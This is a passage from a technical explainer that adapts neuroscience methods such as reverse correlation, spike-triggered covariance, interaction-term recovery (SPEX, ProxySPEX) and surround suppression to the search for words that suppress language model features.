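**Random replacement by plausible words** keeps the text closer to normal. A second model, such as BERT, which predicts missing words from the words on both sides, generates substitutes for each word. This method assumes that the substitutes have no consistent effect of their own, which is often doubtful. For "river", the model might well produce "lake" or "stream", and if those also suppress the feature, "river" will seem to have no effect. A word's measured effect is always relative to that of its typical substitutes, so the choice of the second model sets the baseline.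 When the experimenter replaces several words at once, the substitutes also depend on one another, which weakens the main advantage of noise.

**Gaussian noise in the model's internal activity** is the only one of the four that can be spherically symmetric. The experimenter could add it at the position of "river" in an early layer and record the feature at "bank". Adding it directly to a feature's own input would usually be pointless. An MLP neuron with a single set of weights is already a linear-nonlinear unit, so the average would only recover weights that the experimenter can read directly from the model.

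The method assumes that directions in the model's activity are meaningful units. It produces a direction made up of thousands of numbers, and the experimenter still has to find out which words move the activity that way. Many of the disturbed states may be impossible to produce with any text. As *Reverse correlation* explains, averaging over Gaussian noise estimates a smoothed version of the gradient. For very small disturbances, one backward pass therefore gives the same information with much less computation. Larger noise has an advantage over the gradient because it can push a rectified feature across its threshold when the gradient at zero noise would show nothing. But the experimenter has to choose the size of the noise, and different sizes can give different maps of the same feature.

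Masking words around a known trigger looks like the best of these methods to try first for finding suppressors. It keeps the trigger, gives results in words, and varies the words independently even if they usually occur together. Replacing words with plausible alternatives is then a useful check that an effect doesn't come from broken sentences.

### Attribution methods as reverse correlation

Researchers already use random masks on language models, but for attribution, which means estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output. LIME, one of the best-known attribution methods, alters an input at random and fits a sparse linear model to the results. *LAMP* (2025) also fits a local linear model to a language model's behaviour. *Reverse correlation* shows that LIME with a linear model and no complexity penalty is equivalent to computing a spike-triggered average. When the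 alterations are random masks, the fit is reverse correlation with binary noise.

*ContextCite* (2024) applies this approach to the sources in a language model's context, to find which of them a generated statement depends on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. The procedure repeatedly keeps or removes each source with equal probability and measures the probability of the original output each time. It then converts these probabilities to logits, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limits, and fits a linear model to them.

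To adapt this to a feature, an experimenter would replace the output's logit with the feature's pre-activation and always keep the trigger. Words with negative weights would be candidate suppressors. The procedure fits the weights with LASSO, which penalises their total size and sets small ones to exactly zero. Because usually only a few sources matter, LASSO can fit the weights from fewer masks than there are sources, but it can also erase a weak suppressor. A refinement from *Reverse correlation* is to pair every random stimulus with its opposite. Each mask would be followed by one that removes exactly the words the first one kept, so that every word is present exactly half the time.

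Two related papers come closer to features but look for what activates them. *N2G* (2023) masks one token at a time and defines its importance to a neuron as one minus the ratio of the masked activation to the original. It then uses BERT to suggest substitutes for the important tokens, to find what else activates the neuron. A suppressor would have negative importance, because masking it raises the activation. But *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which uses the same measure, keeps only the tokens whose masking lowers the activation. If a suppressor reduces the original activation to zero, the ratio is undefined. An experimenter could correct both problems by using differences in pre-activation.

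*InverseScope* (2025) starts with a pattern of activity in the model, generates many inputs that produce similar activity, and analyses what they have in common. This resembles collecting the stimuli that preceded spikes, but it avoids waiting for a rare trigger to appear by chance. Finding what suppresses a feature still requires a comparison with all stimuli, because the absence of "river" from the inputs that activate a feature is evidence of suppression only if "river" is common in other texts containing "bank".

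### White noise in image networks

The most direct precedent in machine learning is *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), in which Borji and Lin gave a million images of pure noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. They averaged the images that the network assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, although no single image contained a digit. When they classified real digits by matching them to these averages, they got 25.8 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

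In another test, they added a small patch to half of the zeros in the training set and labelled those images as ones. The averages from the resulting network showed strong activity where the patch had been. Someone who knew nothing about the patch could have found it this way, so noise can reveal inputs that nobody thought to test.

The method worked much less well on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, even with a more structured kind of noise built from patterns common in photographs. The network ResNet152 never chose 564 of the categories in a million noise images, and two other networks put every image in the same category. Matching real images to ResNet152's averages was 0.18 per cent accurate, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Averaging requires some responses, so a sparse feature tested with random strings would present the same difficulty.

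Noise that resembles the data more closely can help. For the handwritten digits, structured noise raised the accuracy from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent. About 100 images from a generator that had learned only faint digit shapes were enough for a usable average, whereas white noise needed about 10,000 before the digits began to appear. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, structured noise did slightly worse than white noise.

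Borji and Lin also computed averages for single units. In the CIFAR-10 network, ReLU left some units inactive, so they had to replace it with tanh, which passes negative values. With a language model, recording pre-activations would avoid altering the network. Borji and Lin did not look specifically for suppressors, and they left second-order analysis to later work. No one appears to have published a comparable white-noise study of language model features, so the text versions described above remain proposals.

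### The dispute over natural stimuli

Visual neuroscientists had already disagreed about how far to depart from normal inputs. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing articles. Felsen and Dan (2005) argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to explain how neurons process what an animal encounters. Most existing ideas came from simple artificial stimuli, and a growing number of researchers doubted that these were enough.

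*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) replied that researchers should build models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones. It listed five ways in which older models of neurons in the primary visual cortex had needed correction. Two of these involve suppression: the contrast effect that mask experiments reveal, and suppression from outside the receptive field. Experimenters had found all five using artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings rather than natural images.

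Rust and Movshon's main objection was that the parts of a natural image are correlated, so it is hard to tell which part caused a response. The toy feature shows the problem if we add a fourth word, "boat", that has no effect on the feature but appears in 80 per cent of the samples with "river" and 20 per cent of those without. With the other inputs present half the time, the mean response is 0.15 with "boat" and 0.6 without it, so "boat" looks like a suppressor with an effect of −0.45. Fitting "boat" and "river" together would remove the error here, because the toy feature is simple. They accepted that such corrections work for simple systems, but for a system of unknown structure the corrections depend on assumptions about how it works.

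It is still unclear whether findings about the retina from artificial stimuli carry over to natural scenes. Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch (2022) write in *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* that most laboratory studies of the retina have assumed they do, and that experiments are now testing this assumption.

Rust and Movshon allowed, as an exception, that natural stimuli may be the best or only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, such as those in higher cortical areas. This exception may matter most for language models, because many of their features fit that description. It makes sense to look for candidate suppressors in ordinary text, establish their effects with altered text, and then return to ordinary text to test whether the resulting map predicts the feature's activation.

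### Maximally informative dimensions

Some analyses can handle correlated stimuli without the conditions that averaging requires. In *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek proposed searching for the direction in stimulus space that carries the most information about whether the neuron fires. They call such directions maximally informative dimensions.

The procedure starts with a guess *v*. It reduces each stimulus to a single number *x*, its projection onto *v*, and makes two histograms of *x*, one for all stimuli and one for those that preceded a spike. If *v* has nothing to do with the response, and isn't correlated with anything that does, the two histograms will match. The measure of their difference is

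*I*(*v*) = Σ *P*(*x* | spike) log<sub>2</sub> [*P*(*x* | spike) / *P*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over the bins of the histogram. An optimizer then adjusts *v* to increase *I*(*v*). The researchers compare the result with the total information per spike, which they estimate by showing the same stimuli repeatedly. If the best single direction falls clearly short of the total, they search for two directions at once, and so on. Because the measure uses the whole histogram, it can also detect an input that suppresses with either sign, which changes the spread of *x* but not its mean.

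For a feature, each text would count in proportion to its activation, and repeats would be unnecessary. If each word in the toy example is present half the time, *t* and *s* each carry 1 bit alone, and *c* carries 0.08. The combination 2*t* + *c* − 2*s* carries 2.08 bits, which is all the available information. But 3*t* + *c* − 3*s* carries just as much, since it separates the eight possible combinations of words equally well, so the method cannot recover exact weights from words that are either present or absent. It also gives *v* and −*v* the same score, so the experimenter has to plot the response against *x* to see which end of the direction suppresses the feature.

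Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on simulated visual and auditory neurons with natural scenes and sounds. The method assumes that the response depends on only a few directions, and it takes more computation than averaging. Someone must first turn each text into a list of numbers, and the method cannot find a suppressor that the list leaves out. The method also does not make rare combinations more common. If "river" never comes before "bank" in the dataset, no analysis of that dataset can show how the feature responds when it does.

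## Covariance and interactions between inputs

Averaging the stimuli that preceded spikes misses an input that suppresses a neuron equally whether it is positive or negative, because the two signs cancel. Spike-triggered covariance (STC) detects such an input by measuring how much those stimuli vary. If large values of either sign prevent spikes, the input will mostly be small before spikes, so it will vary less than it does across all stimuli. Words have no sign, so the closest equivalent for text is to measure how a feature responds to combinations of words.

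### How spike-triggered covariance works

The experimenter shows a neuron random stimuli, usually white noise, and collects the *n* stimuli that preceded its spikes. They then compute the covariance matrix of these stimuli,

*C* = Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *m*)(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *m*)<sup>T</sup> / (*n* − 1)

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is one stimulus written as a column of numbers, *m* is the mean of the collected stimuli, and T turns a column into a row. Each entry on the diagonal is the variance of one part of the stimulus, such as the brightness of one square. The other entries are the covariances between pairs of parts.

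Next, the experimenter compares this matrix with the covariance matrix of all the stimuli. White noise with a variance of 1 has that variance in every direction in stimulus space, so a direction that doesn't affect the neuron should also have a variance of 1 among the stimuli that preceded spikes. The eigenvectors of *C* are a set of perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each one is the variance along it. A direction with a variance above 1 is usually excitatory, because spikes tended to follow large values of either sign, while one with a variance below 1 is usually suppressive.

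Even if a neuron ignored the stimulus, a finite sample would give some variances (eigenvalues) slightly above 1 and others slightly below. In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) measured this scatter by shifting the spikes in time relative to the stimuli, which breaks any link between the two, and repeating the analysis. They did this 500 times and found the range that contained 99 per cent of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If any eigenvalue from the unshifted data fell outside this range, they accepted the most extreme one as significant, then tested the rest in the same way until none fell outside. For a language model feature, the experimenter could run the same kind of test by shuffling the activations among the texts.

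A small example shows what the method adds. Suppose a stimulus has three parts, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the firing rate is proportional to

exp(*x*<sub>1</sub>²/4 − *x*<sub>2</sub>²/2)

Multiplying the probability of each stimulus by its firing rate gives the distribution of stimuli that precede spikes. For *x*<sub>2</sub>, this is exp(−*x*<sub>2</sub>²/2) × exp(−*x*<sub>2</sub>²/2) = exp(−*x*<sub>2</sub>²), a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5. For *x*<sub>1</sub>, the same calculation gives exp(−*x*<sub>1</sub>²/4), which has a variance of 2.

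| Axis | Mean before spikes | Variance before spikes | Effect on firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 2 | excitatory |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0.5 | suppressive |
| *x*<sub>3</sub> | 0 | 1 | none |

The spike-triggered average is zero on every axis, so it would suggest that the neuron ignores the stimulus. The variances expose both effects.

The important directions don't usually match single parts of the stimulus. Suppose the screen instead has two pixels, *p* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and *q* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)/√2. Each pixel has a variance of 1.25 before spikes, so both look mildly excitatory. But their covariance is 0.75, and the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix recover the original axes, with variances of 2 and 0.5. A difference in brightness between the two pixels suppresses this neuron, which their separate variances don't show.

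A direction can also have low variance without being suppressive. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, simulated a neuron that fired only when the stimulus had a large positive value along one direction. That direction had the lowest variance, because the threshold cut off most of the distribution and left a narrow part on one side. The same can happen with a ReLU feature. If its pre-activation follows a standard normal distribution and each sample counts in proportion to its activation, the variance along the feature's own input direction is about 0.43, even lower than for the suppressive axis in the example. The average along that direction distinguishes this case from suppression, because it is about 1.25 instead of zero. Rust and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the direction of the spike-triggered average from every stimulus before computing the covariance.

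An experimenter needs both analyses, because the covariance can also miss a direction that the average reveals. If the response is proportional to exp(*ax*), the mean of the distribution of *x* before spikes shifts, but its variance stays at 1.

### Suppressive filters in the visual cortex

Rust and colleagues used STC to test the standard models of V1 cells. In these models, a simple cell has one filter, and a complex cell has two excitatory filters whose outputs it squares and adds. Neither model includes suppressive filters.

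The recordings covered 18 simple and 41 complex cells in anaesthetised macaques. The stimulus was a row of 8 to 32 bars at the cell's preferred orientation, and each bar turned black or white at random every 10 milliseconds, for 15 to 80 minutes in total. The analysis used the 16 frames before each spike, and with up to 32 bars per frame, that made up to 512 numbers per spike.

STC found suppressive filters in 41 of the 59 cells. It also found one to three extra excitatory filters in every simple cell. One simple cell had three excitatory filters in addition to its spike-triggered average, and four suppressive ones. A complex cell had seven of each. In both cells, the excitatory filters preferred motion in one direction, and almost all the suppressive filters preferred the opposite direction.

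The researchers measured the strength of the suppression by comparing the response to the strongest excitation when suppression was highest and when it was lowest. The resulting suppression index averaged 63 per cent. The suppression was mainly divisive, although models without a subtractive part fitted significantly worse. Only certain stimuli caused it, such as motion in the non-preferred direction. This selectivity is inconsistent with normalization models in which all stimuli suppress equally.

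Rust and colleagues then tested some of the filters by playing them back to the cells as movies. For one complex cell, they showed the strongest excitatory filter at several contrasts, alone and with the strongest suppressive filter added. Adding the suppressive filter reduced the response, which the full model predicted but a model with only the excitatory filters did not. The design matches the earlier experiments with overlaid gratings, except that the researchers found the suppressor using random stimuli instead of choosing it themselves.

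The number of filters that STC finds depends on how many spikes the experimenter records. Rust and colleagues included only cells with at least 50 spikes per stimulus dimension, and the mean was 229, or about 55,000 spikes per cell. They confirmed the dependence in three cells by varying how many spikes they analysed, and they treat their filter counts as lower bounds. Touryan and colleagues had earlier studied complex cells in cats and found two excitatory filters in most cells and no suppressive ones. Rust and colleagues think this is mainly because Touryan and colleagues recorded fewer spikes.

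A standard result about random matrices explains the dependence on the number of spikes. For independent samples, chance alone spreads the variances from about 0.74 to 1.30 when there are 50 spikes for each number in the stimulus, and from 0.87 to 1.14 when there are 229. A suppressive filter that lowers the variance to 0.85 could therefore be distinguished from chance with 229 spikes per number, but not with 50. Finding no suppressive filters in a small sample is weak evidence that a neuron has none.

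Some kinds of suppression don't appear as separate filters in STC. If a dark ring around a bright patch simply subtracts from the response, it appears as negative weights in the spike-triggered average, as in Chichilnisky's retinal cell. Rust and colleagues used only bars at the preferred orientation, so they also could not have found suppression by other orientations. They suggest this may be why some cells had few suppressive filters.

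*Excitatory and suppressive receptive field subunits in awake monkey primary visual cortex* (2007) found up to nine filters per cell, of which one or two excitatory ones dominated. The suppressive filters preferred orientations 45 to 90 degrees from those of the excitatory filters, which may explain cross-orientation suppression. Later work with digital twins suggests that suppression in V1 is broader than this.

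Suppressive filters can make a neuron much more selective. *Cross-orientation suppression in visual area V2* modeled neurons in V2, the area after V1, and compared their predicted responses with and without suppressive filters. The filters made the responses more than eight times as sparse. Giving the filters random orientations reduced the sparseness, so the benefit depended partly on which stimuli they responded to.

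Tanabe and colleagues (2011) found that suppression may help the brain match the two eyes' images in depth perception. The brain judges depth from slight differences between the images, so it has to work out which parts of them show the same thing. A model neuron with only excitatory filters can respond as strongly to a false match as to a correct one. According to the project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the team used STC on V1 neurons and found both excitatory and suppressive filters, arranged so that false matches suppress the response. The images that excite such a neuron most would not show how it avoids responding to false matches.

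### Suitable noise and the meaning of the filters

STC can give wrong results if the random stimuli have an unsuitable distribution. Gaussian white noise is the safest choice because its components are independent and every direction that has no effect keeps a variance of 1. Samengo and Gollisch proved that STC also works for any spherically symmetric distribution, but the variance of the directions that have no effect may then differ from 1.

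Their proof pairs mirror-image stimuli, as Chichilnisky's did for the average. The two stimuli in each pair make opposite contributions to the covariance between an irrelevant direction and any direction perpendicular to it, so these contributions cancel. Every irrelevant direction is therefore an eigenvector, and all of them share the same eigenvalue. The experimenter can look for eigenvalues that differ from this shared value instead of from 1.

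In one of their simulations, the stimuli were 20-dimensional vectors of equal length, and the neuron fired when the values in two dimensions were large. Among the stimuli that made it fire, the variance in each of the other 18 dimensions was about 0.8, because large values in two dimensions left less length for the rest. Comparing these variances with 1 would have led someone to label all 18 dimensions as suppressive. The rescaling step in a transformer also gives the model's activity a nearly fixed length, but the same total reduction in variance, spread over 4,000 dimensions, would lower each variance by less than 0.001.

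If the noise varies more in some directions than in others, the experimenter can sometimes rescale it to be symmetric, run the analysis and convert the results back. Ordinary text is much further from these conditions because its words are strongly correlated. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013) note in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* that most studies had used STC with weakly correlated stimuli.

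Stimuli with only two values can produce false suppressive filters. Rust and colleagues used black and white bars because Gaussian noise has less contrast and made V1 cells fire too little. In some cells with many excitatory filters, they then found apparently suppressive filters made up of a few isolated bars, and simulations confirmed that these could be artefacts. They corrected for this by adjusting the stimuli to vary about equally in all directions. They also tested six cells with both kinds of noise and found similar filters. Random masks of words also have only two values, so an experimenter who applies STC to them should expect the same artefact.

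The filters that STC finds span the space of stimuli that affect the response, but other sets of filters can span the same space, so the ones STC finds may not correspond to physical parts of the neuron or its inputs. Rust and colleagues showed this with a simulated complex cell built from five pairs of overlapping filters, each pair slightly to one side of the last. STC instead returned some filters concentrated in the middle of the receptive field and others that were strong only at its edges. Real complex cells gave very similar results, so their edge filters may come from the same kind of overlap.

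Later methods assume more about the neuron to try to recover more realistic parts. McFarland, Cui and Butts (2013), in *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs*, assume that the neuron sums inputs that have already been rectified, so each one is clearly excitatory or inhibitory. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* clustered the stimuli that preceded spikes and found four parts in a simple cell and eight in a complex one. Clustering describes what leads to spikes, so it seems less suited to finding suppressors.

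### Covariance analysis of a language model feature

Covariance analysis doesn't require spikes, so it can be used on a feature's response, which is a number. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* applied it to the continuous electric currents that 13 retinal cells received from their inputs. The experimenter could add Gaussian noise to the model's activity at the position of "river" and record the feature's response at "bank", as proposed for the average.

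Pre-activations cannot serve as weights, because they can be negative. A simple alternative is the matrix

*H* = mean of (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>mean</sub>) *s*<sub>i</sub> *s*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the pre-activation and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the noise in sample *i*. An irrelevant direction has an eigenvalue of 0, and a suppressive one has a negative eigenvalue. If the pre-activation is *x*<sub>1</sub>²/4 − *x*<sub>2</sub>²/2, for example, the eigenvalues for the three axes are 0.5, −1 and 0. Because every sample contributes, the experimenter doesn't have to wait for the noise to activate the feature.

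The number of dimensions is still a problem. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Rust and colleagues collected an average of 229 spikes per dimension, and matching that ratio here would require about 940,000 active samples. If the noise activated the feature only once in 1,000 runs, this would take almost a billion runs. Adding noise along only 100 chosen directions, such as the decoder directions of 100 SAE features that are active on the text, would reduce the requirement to about 23,000 active samples. The results would also be in terms of features that already have labels. However, the experiment could not discover suppression by anything outside those 100 directions.

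### Interaction terms for the toy feature

STC gives misleading results when applied directly to words that are either present or absent. In the toy feature, the response is above zero only when the trigger *t* is present and the suppressor *s* is absent. Neither word varies among the active samples, so both have a variance of 0, compared with 0.25 among all samples if each word is present in half of them. This drop in variance would mark both words as suppressive, although *t* activates the feature. A word present with probability *p* has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance adds no information to the average.

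Combinations of words contain the additional information. We can write any function of which words are present as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words. A combination's term counts only if all of its words are present, and it equals the response to those words minus the terms for all smaller combinations of them. The trigger alone gives a response of 1, so its term is +1. The suppressor alone gives 0, so its term is 0. Together they also give 0, so the term for the pair is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1.

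| Combination | Response | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1 | +1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *s* | 0 | 0 |
| *tc* | 2 | +1 |
| *ts* | 0 | −1 |
| *cs* | 0 | 0 |
| *tcs* | 0 | −1 |

The suppressor has no term of its own and appears only in combinations that include the trigger. The three-word term is also −1 because the suppressor has to cancel the extra response that the helper *c* adds. When both trigger and helper are present, the suppressor's total effect is therefore −1 − 1 = −2. Together, the terms give

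response = *t*(1 + *c*)(1 − *s*)

so in this small example the suppressor acts like a switch that multiplies the response by zero.

The pre-activation, 2*t* + *c* − 2*s* − 1, has no interactions between inputs, so every interaction in the response comes from rectification. If "river" and "bank" interacted in a real feature's activation but not in its pre-activation, that interaction would also come from rectification.

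Ignoring interactions can leave much of a feature's behaviour unexplained. If each word in the toy example is present half the time, the best model that only adds the effects of single words explains 61 per cent of the variance in the response. Including the effects of pairs raises this to 97 per cent, mostly because of the pair *ts*. If the trigger is always present, single words explain 91 per cent, so interactions matter more when the trigger varies.

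### Recovering interactions from few model calls

A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million triples, too many to test one by one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search feasible by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that most of these contain fewer than five words. In the paper's example, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

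SPEX uses a different interaction term, based on parity. A parity term adds to the output when an even number of its words are present and subtracts the same amount when the number is odd (or the reverse, if the term is negative). Parity terms are uncorrelated with one another when each word is present half the time, so an error in one doesn't spread to the others. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which used terms like those in the table above, failed in practice because it amplified noise.

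The method starts with structured sets of 256 masks. For each set, a Fourier transform of the model's outputs sorts all the parity terms into 256 bins and gives the total for each bin. Because few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term, but the bin's total doesn't show which words that term contains.

To identify the words in a term, SPEX runs the set again with certain words flipped, so that masked words become visible and visible ones are masked. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the flipped words. SPEX chooses which words to flip using an error-correcting code, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the words in the term even if a few of the signs are wrong. After identifying some terms, SPEX accounts for them in the other bins, which can reveal more terms.

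SPEX needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log(*n*) model calls for a text of *n* words. The 3 is the number of ways SPEX sorts the terms into bins, and the 5 sets how many errors the code can correct. The number of calls grows slowly with the length of the text, but it is large even for short texts, at about 20,000 for 100 words.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the terms recovered by SPEX predicted a model's output on 10,000 new random masks for each text. For long inputs, its predictions were up to 20 per cent better than those of methods that score each input separately. SPEX worked with up to about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods that measure interactions were limited to about 20. On questions that require facts from several articles, the combinations of sentences it found agreed with those that human annotators had marked as necessary.

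Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model calls about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that large interactions tend to come with smaller ones among the same inputs. When they removed one input at a time from the most important combinations of inputs in a sentiment task and an image captioning task, the smaller combination was also among the most important in more than 80 per cent of cases.

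This pattern suits gradient boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. A tree splits the data on one word, then splits each part on another, so it builds up combinations one word at a time. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains the trees to predict the outputs, and then calculates the parity terms from the trees without running the language model again. About 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full set did.

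On average across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, which scores each input separately. With the same small number of masks, SPEX often did no better than LASSO, so its accuracy on long texts depends on enough model calls.

In their main experiments, both groups explained model outputs, such as the score for a positive review or the probability of the original answer. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions, but they treated the heads as the inputs to vary. Neither group tried to explain the activation of an SAE feature or a single MLP neuron.

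Adapting these methods to a feature would mean replacing the output with the feature's activation or pre-activation. The masks would have to remove the trigger in some samples, or the experiment could not show whether a suppressor depends on it. The experimenter also couldn't read suppressors directly from the parity terms. In the toy example, the suppressor alone has a parity term of 0.375, although adding it to an empty text does nothing, because this term reflects its average effect over texts with and without the trigger. (The average effect is −0.75, twice the size of the term and with the opposite sign.)

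The parity terms can be converted into the kind of term in the table above, but the conversion multiplies errors by 4 for a pair and by 8 for a triple. It seems safer to use the recovered terms only to choose promising pairs. The experimenter can then measure each interaction directly with the four-text design.

The toy feature suits ProxySPEX well. All of its possible parity terms are non-zero, so every large combination comes with its smaller ones, and a tree can reproduce the response by splitting on the trigger, the suppressor and then the helper. A harder case is a word that lowers a feature when a second word is present and raises it by the same amount when the second word is absent. If each word is present half the time and the second has no effect of its own on average, splitting on either word alone does not improve the tree's fit. Kang and colleagues' method does not need the smaller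 terms, so it could find this pair, but it takes about ten times as much compute.

Long triggers are difficult for both methods. If a feature needs ten particular words to activate, only one random mask in 1,024 leaves them all in place, and the rest mostly produce zero activation. Masking whole phrases or sentences would help, but it could miss a single suppressing word inside a phrase that otherwise activates the feature.

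## Holding the trigger fixed and changing its surroundings

Random masks often remove or break up a feature's trigger. An experimenter who already knows the trigger can keep it in place and change only the text around it. Physiologists studying visual neurons similarly keep one stimulus in the middle of the receptive field and vary what appears in the surround, the region outside the one that makes the cell fire. For a feature, the surround is the context around the trigger.

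### From end-stopping to size tuning

In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded well to a short line but weakly or not at all when the line extended too far at one or both ends. Physiologists call this end-stopping. A line that covers only the end region evokes no response, so mapping the cell with one short line at a time would miss that region.

Later experimenters replaced the line with a round patch of grating and plotted the response against patch size to get a size tuning curve. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, recorded from 352 neurons in V1 of anaesthetised macaques, using eight or nine patch sizes between 0.15 and 15.7 degrees of visual angle. The full moon is about half a degree across. The gratings always had the neuron's preferred orientation and stripe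 width, so only the size changed.

The response typically rose as the patch grew, peaked, and then fell. Cavanaugh and colleagues defined the centre as the smallest patch that gave at least 95 per cent of the maximum response. The surround extended to the size at which the response stopped falling, or to the largest patch if it never did. In the 260 neurons with more than 10 per cent suppression, the surround was about three times as wide as the centre.

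They also showed a ring of grating with a fixed outer edge and varied the size of the hole in the middle. In 150 of 255 neurons, some rings lying wholly outside the centre evoked a response, which would not happen if the centre and surround were separate areas. For one neuron, adding the band between 1.3 and 2.7 degrees to the best patch lowered the response by 20 per cent, but adding it to a ring that evoked no response raised the firing rate to about 30 per cent of its maximum.

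Cavanaugh and colleagues explain this by proposing that the excitatory and suppressive areas overlap, and that each becomes less sensitive when stimulated. A band in the overlap then suppresses the cell if a stimulus in the centre is already driving it, and excites the cell otherwise. Similarly, the same ten words of text might lower a feature's response when it is strong and raise it when it is weak.

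### The suppression index

The suppression index is the drop in response as a share of the response without the surround. If a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for the centre alone and at 8 with the surround added, the index is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. An index of 0 means no suppression, 1 means the surround abolished the response, and a negative value means the surround raised the response.

The index depends on the baseline. For complex cells, Cavanaugh and colleagues subtracted the spontaneous rate from every response. If the neuron in this example fired at 4 spikes per second without a stimulus, subtracting that rate would leave responses of 16 and 4, and the index would rise to 0.75.

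The average index in V1 was 0.38, with a wide spread. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* reports values of 0.24 and 0.31 from similar measurements at two electrodes in human visual cortex.

A size tuning curve can exaggerate suppression. The suppression index compares the highest point on the curve with the response to large patches, and the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. A feature's activation has no such noise, but it varies from one context to another. Comparing the highest activation across nine context lengths with the activation at the longest will therefore usually show a drop, even if the words in the context have no consistent effect. Averaging the curves over many passages before picking the peak reduces this error.

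A single index also doesn't predict every effect of a surround. In *Mechanisms of Surround Suppression Effect on the Contrast Sensitivity of V1 Neurons*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured the lowest contrast at which neurons in cats responded to a central grating, with and without a ring around it. The ring made the neurons less sensitive, but the size of this loss was not correlated with the strength of suppression. Similarly, a context that halves a feature's response to a strong trigger might or might not silence its response to a weak one.

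### Subtraction or division

Repeating the measurement at two trigger strengths helps show how a surround lowers the response. Suppose the centre alone gives 20 spikes per second at high contrast and 10 at low contrast. The table compares a surround that subtracts 6 spikes per second with one that halves the response.

| Centre | Alone | After subtracting 6 | Index | After halving | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
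| strong | 20 | 14 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| weak | 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.5 |

Subtraction gives equal drops but different indices, while halving gives different drops but equal indices. If only the weak centre were tested, the two results, 4 and 5, would be hard to tell apart.

Testing the trigger at two strengths is not always enough to rule out subtraction. In the earlier example of divisive normalization, a mask lowered the responses to three gratings from 47 to 18, from 75 to 50 and from 91 to 84. The drops for the two weaker gratings are 29 and 25, close to the constant drop that subtraction would produce. Only the drop of 7 for the strongest grating rules out subtraction.

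Cavanaugh and colleagues therefore measured whole response curves for 66 neurons, varying the contrast of the centre at each of six ring contrasts from 0 to 50 per cent. They fitted three models to the results. One subtracted an amount that depended on the ring. The response gain model multiplied all responses by the same factor. The contrast gain model treated the ring as if it had lowered the contrast of the centre, like the mask in the normalization example.

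Subtraction fitted best in fewer than a quarter of the neurons. But the average errors were close. The subtractive model's was 2.38, not far above those of the contrast gain model (2.24) and the response gain model (2.15). A model that combined both kinds of gain had a lower average error, 1.82. Cavanaugh and colleagues conclude that the surround acts by some form of division, partly because earlier studies had found the same. They also point out that large patches pushed only 2 of 106 neurons below their spontaneous rate, as expected if the surround scales the response down.

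For a feature, this test is safer to run on pre-activations, because rectification can make subtraction look like multiplication. The toy feature's response is 1 for the trigger and 2 for the trigger with the helper, and the suppressor lowers both to 0, as multiplying by zero would. But the pre-activations fall from 1 to −1 and from 2 to 0, so the suppressor subtracts 2 in both cases.

For pre-activations, a slope can replace the suppression index. The slope is the difference between the two suppressed values divided by the difference between the two unsuppressed ones. In the table, it is (14 − 4)/(20 − 10) = 1 for subtraction and (10 − 5)/(20 − 10) = 0.5 for halving. Adding a constant to every value leaves the slope unchanged. With three or more strengths, if the slope changes across the range, this suggests something other than simple subtraction or scaling. In the normalization example,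 the slope is close to 1 between the two weaker gratings and about 2 between the two stronger ones.

Text has no equivalent of visual contrast, so the experimenter has to vary the trigger's strength by using different words that activate the feature to different degrees, or the same word with and without a helper. Different words may also interact differently with the context, so using several words at each strength would be better than using one.

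### Rings that differ from the centre

Size tuning shows how much the surround suppresses a cell, but not which properties of the surround matter. To find out, experimenters keep the central grating the same and change the surrounding ring one property at a time.

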